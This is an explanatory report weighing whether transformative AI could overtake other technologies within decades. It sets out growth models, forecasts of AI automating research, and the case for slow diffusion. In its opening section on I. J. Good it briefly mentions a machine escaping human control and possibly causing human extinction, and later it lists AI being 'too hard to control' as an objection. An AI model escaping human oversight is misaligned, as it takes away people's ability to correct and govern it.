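# Could Transformative AI Arrive Fast Enough to Make Most Other Technological Progress Obsolete?

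## What the claim says and how it could be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which otherwise need human thought, such as writing, programming or planning an experiment. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some researchers and company leaders expect it within years or decades. They think AI will automate research, and then most other work, so quickly that it overtakes existing industries and most inventions now in development. Others expect AI to be a large but ordinary technology, or expect the acceleration to stall wherever machines cannot take over the work. The dispute matters to anyone deciding today whether to start a fifteen-year research programme.

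### Good's "last invention"

The best-known form of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

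Good adds in the same sentence that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that later writers often omit this condition. It matters because people can stop inventing only if the machine works on their behalf. A machine outside human control might also end human invention, but probably not because people no longer needed to invent. Good seems to have grown less hopeful with age. A long-time assistant told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and in an unpublished 1998 note Good wrote that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

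The argument is short. It includes no reason why each round of improvement should take less time than the one before, and it moves quickly from designing machines to inventing everything else. The idea has nonetheless become something close to a corporate aim. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute notes that Demis Hassabis, who leads the AI company Google DeepMind, speaks of "solving intelligence" in order to "solve everything else".

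### Speed, breadth and obsolescence

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces. He was wrong about the date, but the rest of his reasoning did not depend on it. The modern claim can also be separated into a prediction about timing and reasoning that does not depend on that prediction.

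The claim has three parts. The first is speed, meaning whether the change takes years, decades or longer. The second is breadth, meaning whether a single technology displaces work in most industries or only in a few. The third is obsolescence, meaning that AI offers something so much better that the alternatives lose most of their value. Any of these can hold without the others. Nuclear weapons changed warfare within a few years but left most civilian industries much as they were. Electricity eventually reached almost every industry, but it took decades, and it led to many further inventions, such as the telephone and the light bulb, whereas the obsolescence claim implies there would be fewer.

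Obsolescence needs more care still, since people use the word for several different things.

In the most familiar sense of obsolescence, a new technology replaces an existing industry, as motor vehicles replaced horses and motorboats replaced sailing boats. An industry that loses its central role can still survive as a sport or a luxury. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, that total spending on horses and sailing boats has since risen and fallen with technology and taste but has never approached zero.

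A research project can also become obsolete by being overtaken, which means that AI delivers a better answer before the project yields its benefits. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, lists OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the signs that AI is speeding up research. Although no industry disappeared, a mathematician several years into a separate attempt on that question would have lost the main reward for the work, whatever the side results were worth.

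In its most far-reaching sense, the claim means that human invention outside AI stops being an important source of progress. This has no historical example, but *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) described a hypothetical world in which people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. A human chemist in that world might still discover a drug now and then, but the supply of new drugs would not depend on it. Old industries could continue, and people might travel on the same railways for decades after human engineers had stopped making useful contributions to them.

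A forecast that AI will make "other progress" obsolete is about where progress will come from, not whether it will continue, because technologies that AI itself invents do not count as "other." AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made some slow laboratory work on those shapes less valuable. It also gave biologists a new tool, added to human knowledge, and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. If AI went on to invent most of the century's medicines and materials, technological progress would be faster than ever, and only the other ways of achieving it would be obsolete.

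### General-purpose and transformative technologies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are standard examples. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI already appears to have all three traits: adoption is high and rising, the core models are improving rapidly, and there is a burst of innovation in related products such as coding assistants and specialised chips.

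Calling AI transformative means more than this, although usage varies. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) collected four definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed a scale with three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI would have an impact comparable to that of electricity. "Radically transformative" AI would have an impact comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This top level corresponds to Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition and to the meaning of "transformative AI" adopted at the start of this report. Much confusion comes from mixing up these levels, because a person who calls AI "transformative" in a business report may mean only a change on the scale of electricity.

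Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that no single technology has clearly produced a change of the top kind by itself. Such changes came from clusters of technologies combined with other social factors. This is some reason to doubt that AI will be the first exception. But AI is arguably a method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language systems, machine vision and robotics.

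Trammell and Korinek prefer an economic test, under which AI is transformative once it makes capital (machines, buildings and software) a close enough substitute for human labour to drive growth on its own. Investment can increase the number of machines far faster than the number of workers, so past that point the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

The way current systems work makes such a substitution at least conceivable. A large language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code, then train it further by rewarding answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal, issues a command such as a web search or a piece of code to run, reads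 the result and chooses the next step, until the task is finished or the attempt fails. Training models, running them and testing research ideas all require computing power, or compute. According to Carollo and colleagues, training a single leading model can occupy tens of thousands of processors in one data centre, while much of the research consists of small trial runs, and the methods that succeed are used in the next large run. Those trial runs are software work of the sort that agents can do.

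### From growth rates to levels

Most attempts to measure a transformation start from gross domestic product (GDP). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* defines GDP as the value of all the goods and services a country produces in one year, using price to measure value. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and gross world product is the equivalent of GDP for the whole world.

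Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a common version of the underlying equation:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is total factor productivity (TFP). For small changes, output growth is roughly the growth of A plus 0.7 times labour growth plus 0.3 times capital growth. If labour grows by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent, together they account for 1.6 percentage points of output growth. If output grew by 2.5 percent, the remaining 0.9 points are TFP growth. Economists interpret TFP growth as technological progress, although it also includes the effects of anything else left out of the equation.

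Explosive growth means growth about ten times as fast as today's, usually defined as 20 to 30 percent a year or more. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold is a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent. Using the previous peak excludes recoveries. An economy that fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 90 in a year would have grown by 50 percent that year, but it would still be smaller than before the fall.

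Small differences in annual growth rates lead to large differences in income over time, because each year's growth builds on the last. At an annual growth rate g, income after 15 years is (1 + g)^15 times its starting level.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years (today = 1) | Years needed to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 51 | 2.6 |

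The first row is roughly the pace at which the developed world has grown since the Industrial Revolution. Several East Asian economies sustained about 10 percent for long periods while catching up with richer countries, but no economy at the technological frontier has done so. Growth of 16.6 percent a year is below the usual threshold for explosive growth, yet it produces a tenfold rise in 15 years, compared with about 116 years at 2 percent. Growth below the threshold could therefore still make the world unrecognisable within one research career. Forecasters disagree widely about which row to expect.

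### What GDP can miss

Growth figures would be a convenient test of the whole claim if GDP tracked technology closely. It does so only loosely.

GDP leaves out most of the value of free services. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI had an estimated 400 million weekly users but about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. This is consumer surplus, the benefit people receive beyond what they pay. Worldwide consumer revenue from the same kind of product was around $14.2 billion in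 2025.

The estimate is rough. The offers were hypothetical, and the median value was only about $11, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for most of the total. The estimate could also be too low, because 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500 and the calculation ignores any value above that amount. A follow-up survey by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the figure at $183 billion in July 2026, with more users but a slightly lower value for each. Even taken at face value, the total is about half a percent of US GDP, which means the official figures miss some real value, but so far nothing on the scale of an industrial revolution.

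Changes in how firms work are harder to see, and Coyle and Poquiz expect conventional statistics to register them only after long lags. They draw a comparison with the steam engine. If statisticians of the time had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, the tables would have shown rising quantities of steam engines and cotton, but not the factory system, which was the actual transformation. Detecting that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers.

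Better surveys could in principle repair both of these gaps. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes a flaw that they could not repair. Real growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods, in which each good counts in proportion to its share of spending:

growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

An imaginary economy produces only food, and 5 percent more of it every year, so its real GDP grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and once performances are established, their number grows by 1 percent a year. When people spend half their money on each, real GDP grows by 3 percent. As food becomes more plentiful, spending shifts towards music, and growth falls towards 1 percent. People have as much food as they would have had without music, and they have music as well, yet measured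 growth is much lower. TFP has the same flaw because economists calculate it from real GDP.

Trammell's other, more realistic example is the *Canterbury Tales*. Anyone with a browser can open as many copies as they like for free, so the output of old books has in effect exploded. This has barely affected GDP, because readers now spend their money on new books, which remain scarce. If AI made today's goods almost free and people moved their spending to things that stayed scarce, a technological explosion could likewise have little effect on measured GDP growth.

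Trammell grants that countries that are richer by GDP are nearly always better places to live, and that GDP and prosperity have risen together over decades. The examples show that the two can diverge but not how far they will, and Trammell declines to put odds on the possible paths. Still, this is enough to rule out GDP as the only measure. Slow growth would not refute a technological break, and fast growth would not prove one, because a boom in data-centre construction adds to GDP before the data centres do anything useful.

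No growth figure could refute the claim, so it needs another test, and each sense of obsolescence suggests a different one. The evidence that AI is replacing an industry would be falling sales and employment there while customers switch to an AI-based substitute. The measure of overtaken research would be the share of projects that teams abandon, or finish too late to be of use, because AI reached the result first. The decline of human invention is the hardest to observe. One would have to take the most valuable new drugs, materials and machines of a given year and count those in which people working without AI had made the decisive step.

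### The main positions

People who expect a fast transformation think AI will automate most research, including AI research, and then most work, and will overtake most other technologies within years or decades. A second group expects slow diffusion, where diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version to wide and effective use. They see AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects will be large but will take decades to arrive, as those of electricity did. A third group, which includes Frey, expects bottlenecks. They think AI will bring large gains, but that weak links, the essential tasks that improve only slowly, will limit the total however capable the machines become.

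## The case that AI will overtake other technologies within decades

People who hold the fast view expect AI to do the work of more scientists and engineers than any education system could train. Progress would then speed up in most fields within the same few years, and AI would produce many of the inventions that people are now working towards.

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He argued that such systems would first automate AI research and make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Progress in robotics and the other sciences would then speed up, and the economy would grow by 30 percent a year or more.

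In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. His estimate allows for slow experiments, scarce data and institutional delays. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes his description of it as "a country of geniuses in a data center". Hassabis told CBS in April 2025 that AI might help to cure all disease within about a decade, and told the Guardian that August that the change could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster.

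If Amodei is right, AI will overtake most long research projects in biology, though hospitals and drug companies could survive as industries. Hassabis's comparison is broader, but it leaves open which industries or inventions would lose their value. All three men also have a financial stake in AI. The reasoning is easier to check in papers that express the mechanism in equations.

### Labour that money can buy

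A firm can buy more machines and hire workers away from other firms. A whole economy cannot add workers this way, because the total number of workers depends on birth rates some twenty years earlier.

A summary by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, illustrates the limit with laptops. Giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them would raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would add very little, because nobody would be free to use them. If the laptop manufacturer could also produce AI systems that do any work a person can do with a laptop, there would no longer be a shortage of users.

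The next step in the argument is a feedback loop. AI workers produce output, and part of it pays for the chips and electricity to run more AI workers, which produce still more. This workforce can expand without waiting for a new generation of people to grow up. Some of the AI workers do research, and their ideas make every worker and machine more productive.

Three imaginary economies all follow the equation from the previous section, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3. Each starts with 100 units of labour, 100 units of machines and an output of 100. Each invests a fifth of its output every year, and machines never wear out.

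- Fixed labour: the number of workers never changes, so all investment goes into machines.
- AI labour: investment buys machines and AI workers in equal amounts, at the same price.
- AI labour and ideas: as above, but each doubling of labour and machines also raises productivity (A) by about 25 percent, because research grows along with everything else.

| Economy | Output after 10 years | Output after 20 years | Growth in year 20 |
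|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labour | 145 | 176 | 1.6% |
| AI labour | 259 | 673 | 10% |
| AI labour and ideas | 429 | 3,737 | 31% |

If labour is fixed, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 23 percent, and each further doubling takes twice as many machines as the last, so growth dwindles. New technology sustains growth in the real economy, but people have to invent it, and their number is also limited. If AI supplies the labour, doubling the inputs doubles output, so growth stays at 10 percent. Adding new ideas raises that to two and a half times the output, and growth accelerates.

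Erdil and Besiroglu base the 25 percent on an estimate for the US economy in which doubling research effort yields about 0.32 doublings of productivity. The yield is low because ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Even so, they calculate that growth will accelerate if doubling every input that money can buy, at a given level of technology, raises output by more than about 60 percent. Doubling machines alone raises it by only 23 percent, which fits today's steady growth. Doubling both machines and AI workers would easily raise it by more than 60 percent.

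The growth rate depends heavily on the price of an AI worker, which the example sets for easy arithmetic. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this price from the cost of hardware. Their best guess is that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 basic operations a second, and a computer that powerful cost roughly $15,000 in 2023. At that price, their model gives growth above 30 percent a year even without new technology, provided the economy invests about 20 percent of its output, as Western countries have often done. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also a credible estimate, the price rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. Cheaper hardware could close this gap in a little over eight years, the time prices take to fall tenfold if they halve every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume.

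The estimate has other weaknesses, and Erdil and Besiroglu name most of them. It leaves out the effect of soaring demand on chip prices and the cost of robots, though an industrial welding robot alone costs about $100,000. It also assumes that software can use hardware as efficiently as the brain does. However, developers can train one AI system and copy it millions of times, and they can choose the best one to copy.

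If the argument works, AI would take over most jobs. That alone would make few technologies obsolete, since AI workers without new ideas would build the same cars and houses in larger numbers. AI could make many other technologies obsolete only if it also did research. Once most researchers were AI systems, most new ideas would come from them, and human invention would no longer be an important source of progress.

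### Twelve thousand years of growth

A version of this loop seems to have run before, with people in place of AI. For most of history, new ideas such as better ways to grow wheat led to more food, more food led to more people, and more people had more ideas. Open Philanthropy's summary gives an example in which every 100 ideas allow the population to double. A small population might need 3,000 years to have 100 ideas. The doubled population has the next 100 sooner, and growth speeds up with each doubling.

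*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE and finds that the larger the economy was, the faster it tended to grow. The estimates start at $1.6 billion a year, which is four million people living on about $400 each, and reach about $74 trillion in 2019. Roodman fitted a model with random shocks, so that history could have gone faster or slower, and ran it forward from 2019. In the median run, output becomes infinite in 2047. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that the median date for the first year of 30 percent growth in Roodman's model is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

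Output cannot become infinite, so the model must fail at some point. The important question is whether it fails before growth gets anywhere near 30 percent. One discouraging precedent is from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected world population in much the same way and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote.

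Economic growth has also stopped accelerating. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by around 2 percent a year since about 1900. Roodman's own tests show that growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicts from earlier history, and that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it predicts.

Davidson's explanation is that the feedback loop between output and population broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children even as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that we should expect steady growth in this situation, because if ideas keep getting harder to find, a steadily growing population is only enough to keep growth constant. AI workers would restore the loop, because extra output would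 again increase the number of minds producing ideas.

This answers the objection, but if the old pattern ended when the population stopped responding to output, extending the old curve to 2043 reveals almost nothing about timing. The date of any new acceleration would depend on when AI can replace workers, and 12,000 years of data contain no information about that. In the technical paper behind the model, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman offers the exercise as an "outside view", a check on the reasonable expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, and it works better as that check than as a forecast.

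The mechanism is also in doubt. Many economic historians see one large change around the Industrial Revolution where Davidson sees a gradual acceleration, and the ancient figures are too rough to settle the matter. The best evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from each other. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which is striking but based on only five cases.

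Davidson's conclusions are cautious for a report often cited in support of the fast view. Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI could do everything that workers do, and at no less than 10 percent this century after allowing for the possibility that such AI does not arrive in time. There is also at least a 25 percent chance, by Davidson's estimate, that growth slows until the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so. Economic data in 2021 showed no early signs of an acceleration, which Davidson concedes was a reason to doubt that one would come within about twenty years.

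History can help us estimate how fast change will come, but it is little help in judging whether other technologies will become obsolete in any sense. Output rose through farming, steam power and electricity, and nothing in the growth curve suggests that one technology will displace the rest.

### Nine objections and rough odds

Erdil and Besiroglu give the most systematic review of the economic case. Besides the ideas loop and cheap AI workers, they describe how incomplete automation could cause a burst of growth. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of tasks almost free. People and equipment move to the remaining tenth, which now gets ten times the resources. Those tasks are also the only ones still limiting output. If the elasticity of substitution (how easily one task can replace another) is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Over ten years, that would be growth of nearly 60 percent a year.

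Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument least. It assumes almost unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, but they estimate that all the computing hardware that existed in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. Such a burst would also end once the automation was complete. It would transform how existing industries work, but people would still do the most important tasks, possibly including much of research.

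They then consider nine reasons why AI that can replace most workers might still not produce explosive growth, and judge how likely each is to be decisive.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains are enormous, and limits would need lasting worldwide cooperation | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold | 10–33% |
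| Automation is too gradual | It is unlikely to take more than 30 to 40 years, and the last tasks add the most output | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, such as a quarter | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors in GDP figures show no consistent bias | 10–33% |
| Research becomes much harder | Cheap AI workers raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% |
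| People prefer human-made goods and services | Output could still rise about eightfold with a quarter of tasks left to people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit output | The economy is still very far from those limits | 1–10% |

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. They expect AI controls to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. But the British bans were meant to keep a technology from foreigners, and a government would find it much easier to keep AI out of its own hospitals and courts.

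The objection about scarce resources is harder to dismiss than the figures for land and energy suggest. In the past, growth sped up by a factor of about 30 before slow population growth became a limit. Using that as a base rate, Erdil and Besiroglu get a 40 percent chance that some new limit appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. They lower the figure because the most plausible limits they can think of (land, energy and capital) seem to leave enough room, and because the switch to AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if a limit did apply. But the limit that matters may not be on their list, just as someone in 1800 might not have thought of falling birth rates.

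Each of the nine objections has a small chance of blocking explosive growth, but if they were independent, the ranges in the table would imply a 43 to 91 percent chance that at least one of them does. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true figure is lower because the objections overlap. Several depend on tasks being hard to substitute for one another, and if very capable AI can get around one obstacle, it can probably get around others.

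They conclude that if AI able to do most or all human work arrives this century, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything under 20 percent unreasonably low. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a shorter account of the same research, puts the odds at "perhaps slightly better than even". Though careful, these estimates are still judgements. "This century" also leaves more than seventy years, so someone could accept them and still expect nothing dramatic before 2060.

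### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, expect much faster progress. They measure research effort instead of economic output, and conclude that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They illustrate this by compressing the last century into the decade after 1925. People would have walked on the moon by mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

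The calculation starts from trends in early 2025. Developers were increasing the computation in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were reducing the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these increased effective training computation more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was also falling about tenfold a year. Work that cost $20 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in late 2022 cost about four cents with a better model less than three years later. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Combined with the tenfold fall in running costs, this means the number of AI workers of a fixed ability could grow 25-fold every year.

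MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort is growing about 600 times faster than human research effort, because it rises 25-fold a year (an increase of 2,400 percent) while the number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent. This figure compares growth rates, not amounts of research. While AI contributes only a small part of all research, even very rapid growth in its contribution adds little to the total.

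The comparison starts to matter at what they call parity, when AI adds as much to research as a second set of human researchers would. After that, AI determines how fast total research effort grows. They think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. If AI systems did the work of 100,000 expert researchers and there were about ten million human researchers, AI research effort growing 25-fold a year would reach parity in under eighteen months.

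How much extra effort would a century in a decade take? MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so ten times as many researchers make progress only about 5.6 times as fast. The exponent −2.4 means that each advance makes the next one harder. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by a steady 1.25 percent a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort has to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow by 40 percent a year, a total increase of about 620-fold over the decade. Without the initial jump, effort has to double every year, an increase of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

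This leaves out experiments and equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. They then compare it with how much AI research effort might grow in the ten years after parity.

| | Increase in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed if thinking is enough | 600 to 1,000 times |
| Needed with an allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000 times |
| Expected if training runs stop growing | 10 million times |
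| Expected if training runs keep growing and AI improves itself | 100 trillion times |

They think the result does not depend on ever more computing power because it holds even if training runs stop growing. In that case, developers have run into a limit such as electricity supply, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing power for running models still doubles each year. Together, these produce a fivefold rise each year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (Their text at one point gives "ten billion-fold", but the annual rates multiply to ten million.) This exceeds the stricter requirement about a thousandfold.

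This is still a large margin, but it depends on data centres continuing to expand. In this case, only the training runs stop growing, while the computing power for running AI workers rises a thousandfold. If that computing power stopped growing too, better algorithms alone would provide about 10,000 times more effort, which only just meets the stricter requirement. Algorithms also might not keep improving at that pace without more computing power for testing them.

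In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a more serious problem, which they credit to Trammell. Their equation assumes that a thousandfold increase in researchers always helps by the same proportion, however many there already are. In practice, the work that many researchers can do side by side may run out, leaving steps that have to happen one after another. In an equation that allows for this limit, ten million times more effort raises the growth of technology from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, only slightly more than the tenfold speed-up they need. But effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade. If it rises at a steady rate, growth averages about 10.6 percent a year, which gives seventy years of progress in ten. That would still be extraordinary, but it falls short of the hundred years they need, even before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and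 Moorhouse accept that under this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

They give several reasons why slow experiments should not prevent the acceleration. AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest far more carefully than people can. They could also study a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. A century of progress in a decade is an average across fields, so it does not require every field to speed up. They say it could happen even with no progress in medicine or high-energy physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced far enough.

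If the calculation is correct, AI would overtake a great deal of research, and human researchers would contribute a shrinking share of new ideas. This matters to anyone deciding whether to start a long project, though it does not follow that AI would overtake any particular one. A fifteen-year programme in pure mathematics would be very vulnerable, while a clinical trial that must follow patients for that long might lose little of its value. AlphaFold has overtaken some laboratory work but not all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce as many protein structures as AlphaFold did in one, but laboratories still do the finer work on how those proteins bind to drugs.

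Faster research would not by itself replace existing industries, because somebody still has to build the new products. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" in which AI would design robots, and the robots would build factories, power stations and more robots, until output doubled every few years or even every few months. They see room for this growth because human energy use equals only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Of the arguments for the fast view, this one comes closest to showing that today's industries would become obsolete, but it also depends most on machines that do not yet exist. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse judged general-purpose robots to be about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", and they expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable ones.

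## The case that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did

People who expect slow change see AI as a technology that somebody has to turn into products, prove safe, buy and learn to use. Those steps took decades with electricity and computers. People who expect fast change see AI instead as a new supply of workers. The best-known version of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

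"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. It describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025 and people spend a growing part of their working time controlling it. It rejects the view that AI is like a separate species whose abilities alone determine what happens to society.

### From method to everyday use

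Narayanan and Kapoor think people who discuss "AI progress" mix up several processes that run at different speeds. Narayanan divides these processes into four stages in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Developing products | An AI code editor | A capable system may still be unreliable |
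| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

A breakthrough in the first stage does not remove the obstacles in the other three. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better at chess than any person after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and data from those drives improved the software. But that loop took more than two decades. Mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers could make each round of testing only a little more ambitious than the last.

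They defend such caution with an example from medicine. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found.

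Another obstacle, besides safety, is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI systems to learn it through use, separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules and trade secrets limit how much one firm's experience can help another.

They also doubt that exam results show how useful AI is. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored among the top tenth of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Radiology is a more telling case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later the profession still exists, and Narayanan points out that forecasters expect it to grow for decades. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, as the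 expected growth does not seem to come from some particular skill that radiologists have and AI lacks.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities advance quickly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against their view. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that better AI cannot remove the later obstacles. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

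Slow diffusion protects industries more than research projects. An industry disappears only after its customers have switched, which happens in the later of the four stages, but a research project can be overtaken in the first, because a single laboratory with a capable model is enough to find the answer. Slow diffusion would not have helped the mathematician working on the Navier–Stokes problem. It gives more protection to someone developing a new battery, because a better battery designed by AI would also need testing, factories and buyers.

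### The position in November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they founded the research organisation STABL. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The clearest change concerns automated research. The 2025 guide described the field as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and explained why the subject barely came up in the original essay. In 2026, measuring progress towards it is the first item on the research agenda, because the three want early warning of its effects. They still doubt most forecasts of it, because these usually rest on tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended research, AI agents wrote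 papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so this result could soon be out of date. The result also concerns only the speed of invention, and their prediction of slow change does not depend on that.

Kapoor and colleagues still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities will, but they now put more emphasis on removing the obstacles. They agree, for example, that years-long clinical trials are a reason to doubt that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, but they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. They also criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

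The forecast that AI will take decades to spread is less firm than it first appears, because it depends partly on politics. Governments and firms may be able to reform the steps that slow adoption, and some of the delays in adopting earlier technologies were avoidable.

### Electricity in the factory

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery the following year. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces the shift from steam to electricity that followed. In 1889 American factories had electric motors totaling just over 15,000 horsepower, about 0.3 percent of the power that drove their machines. Steam still supplied around 80 percent at the turn of the century. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78 percent in 1929.

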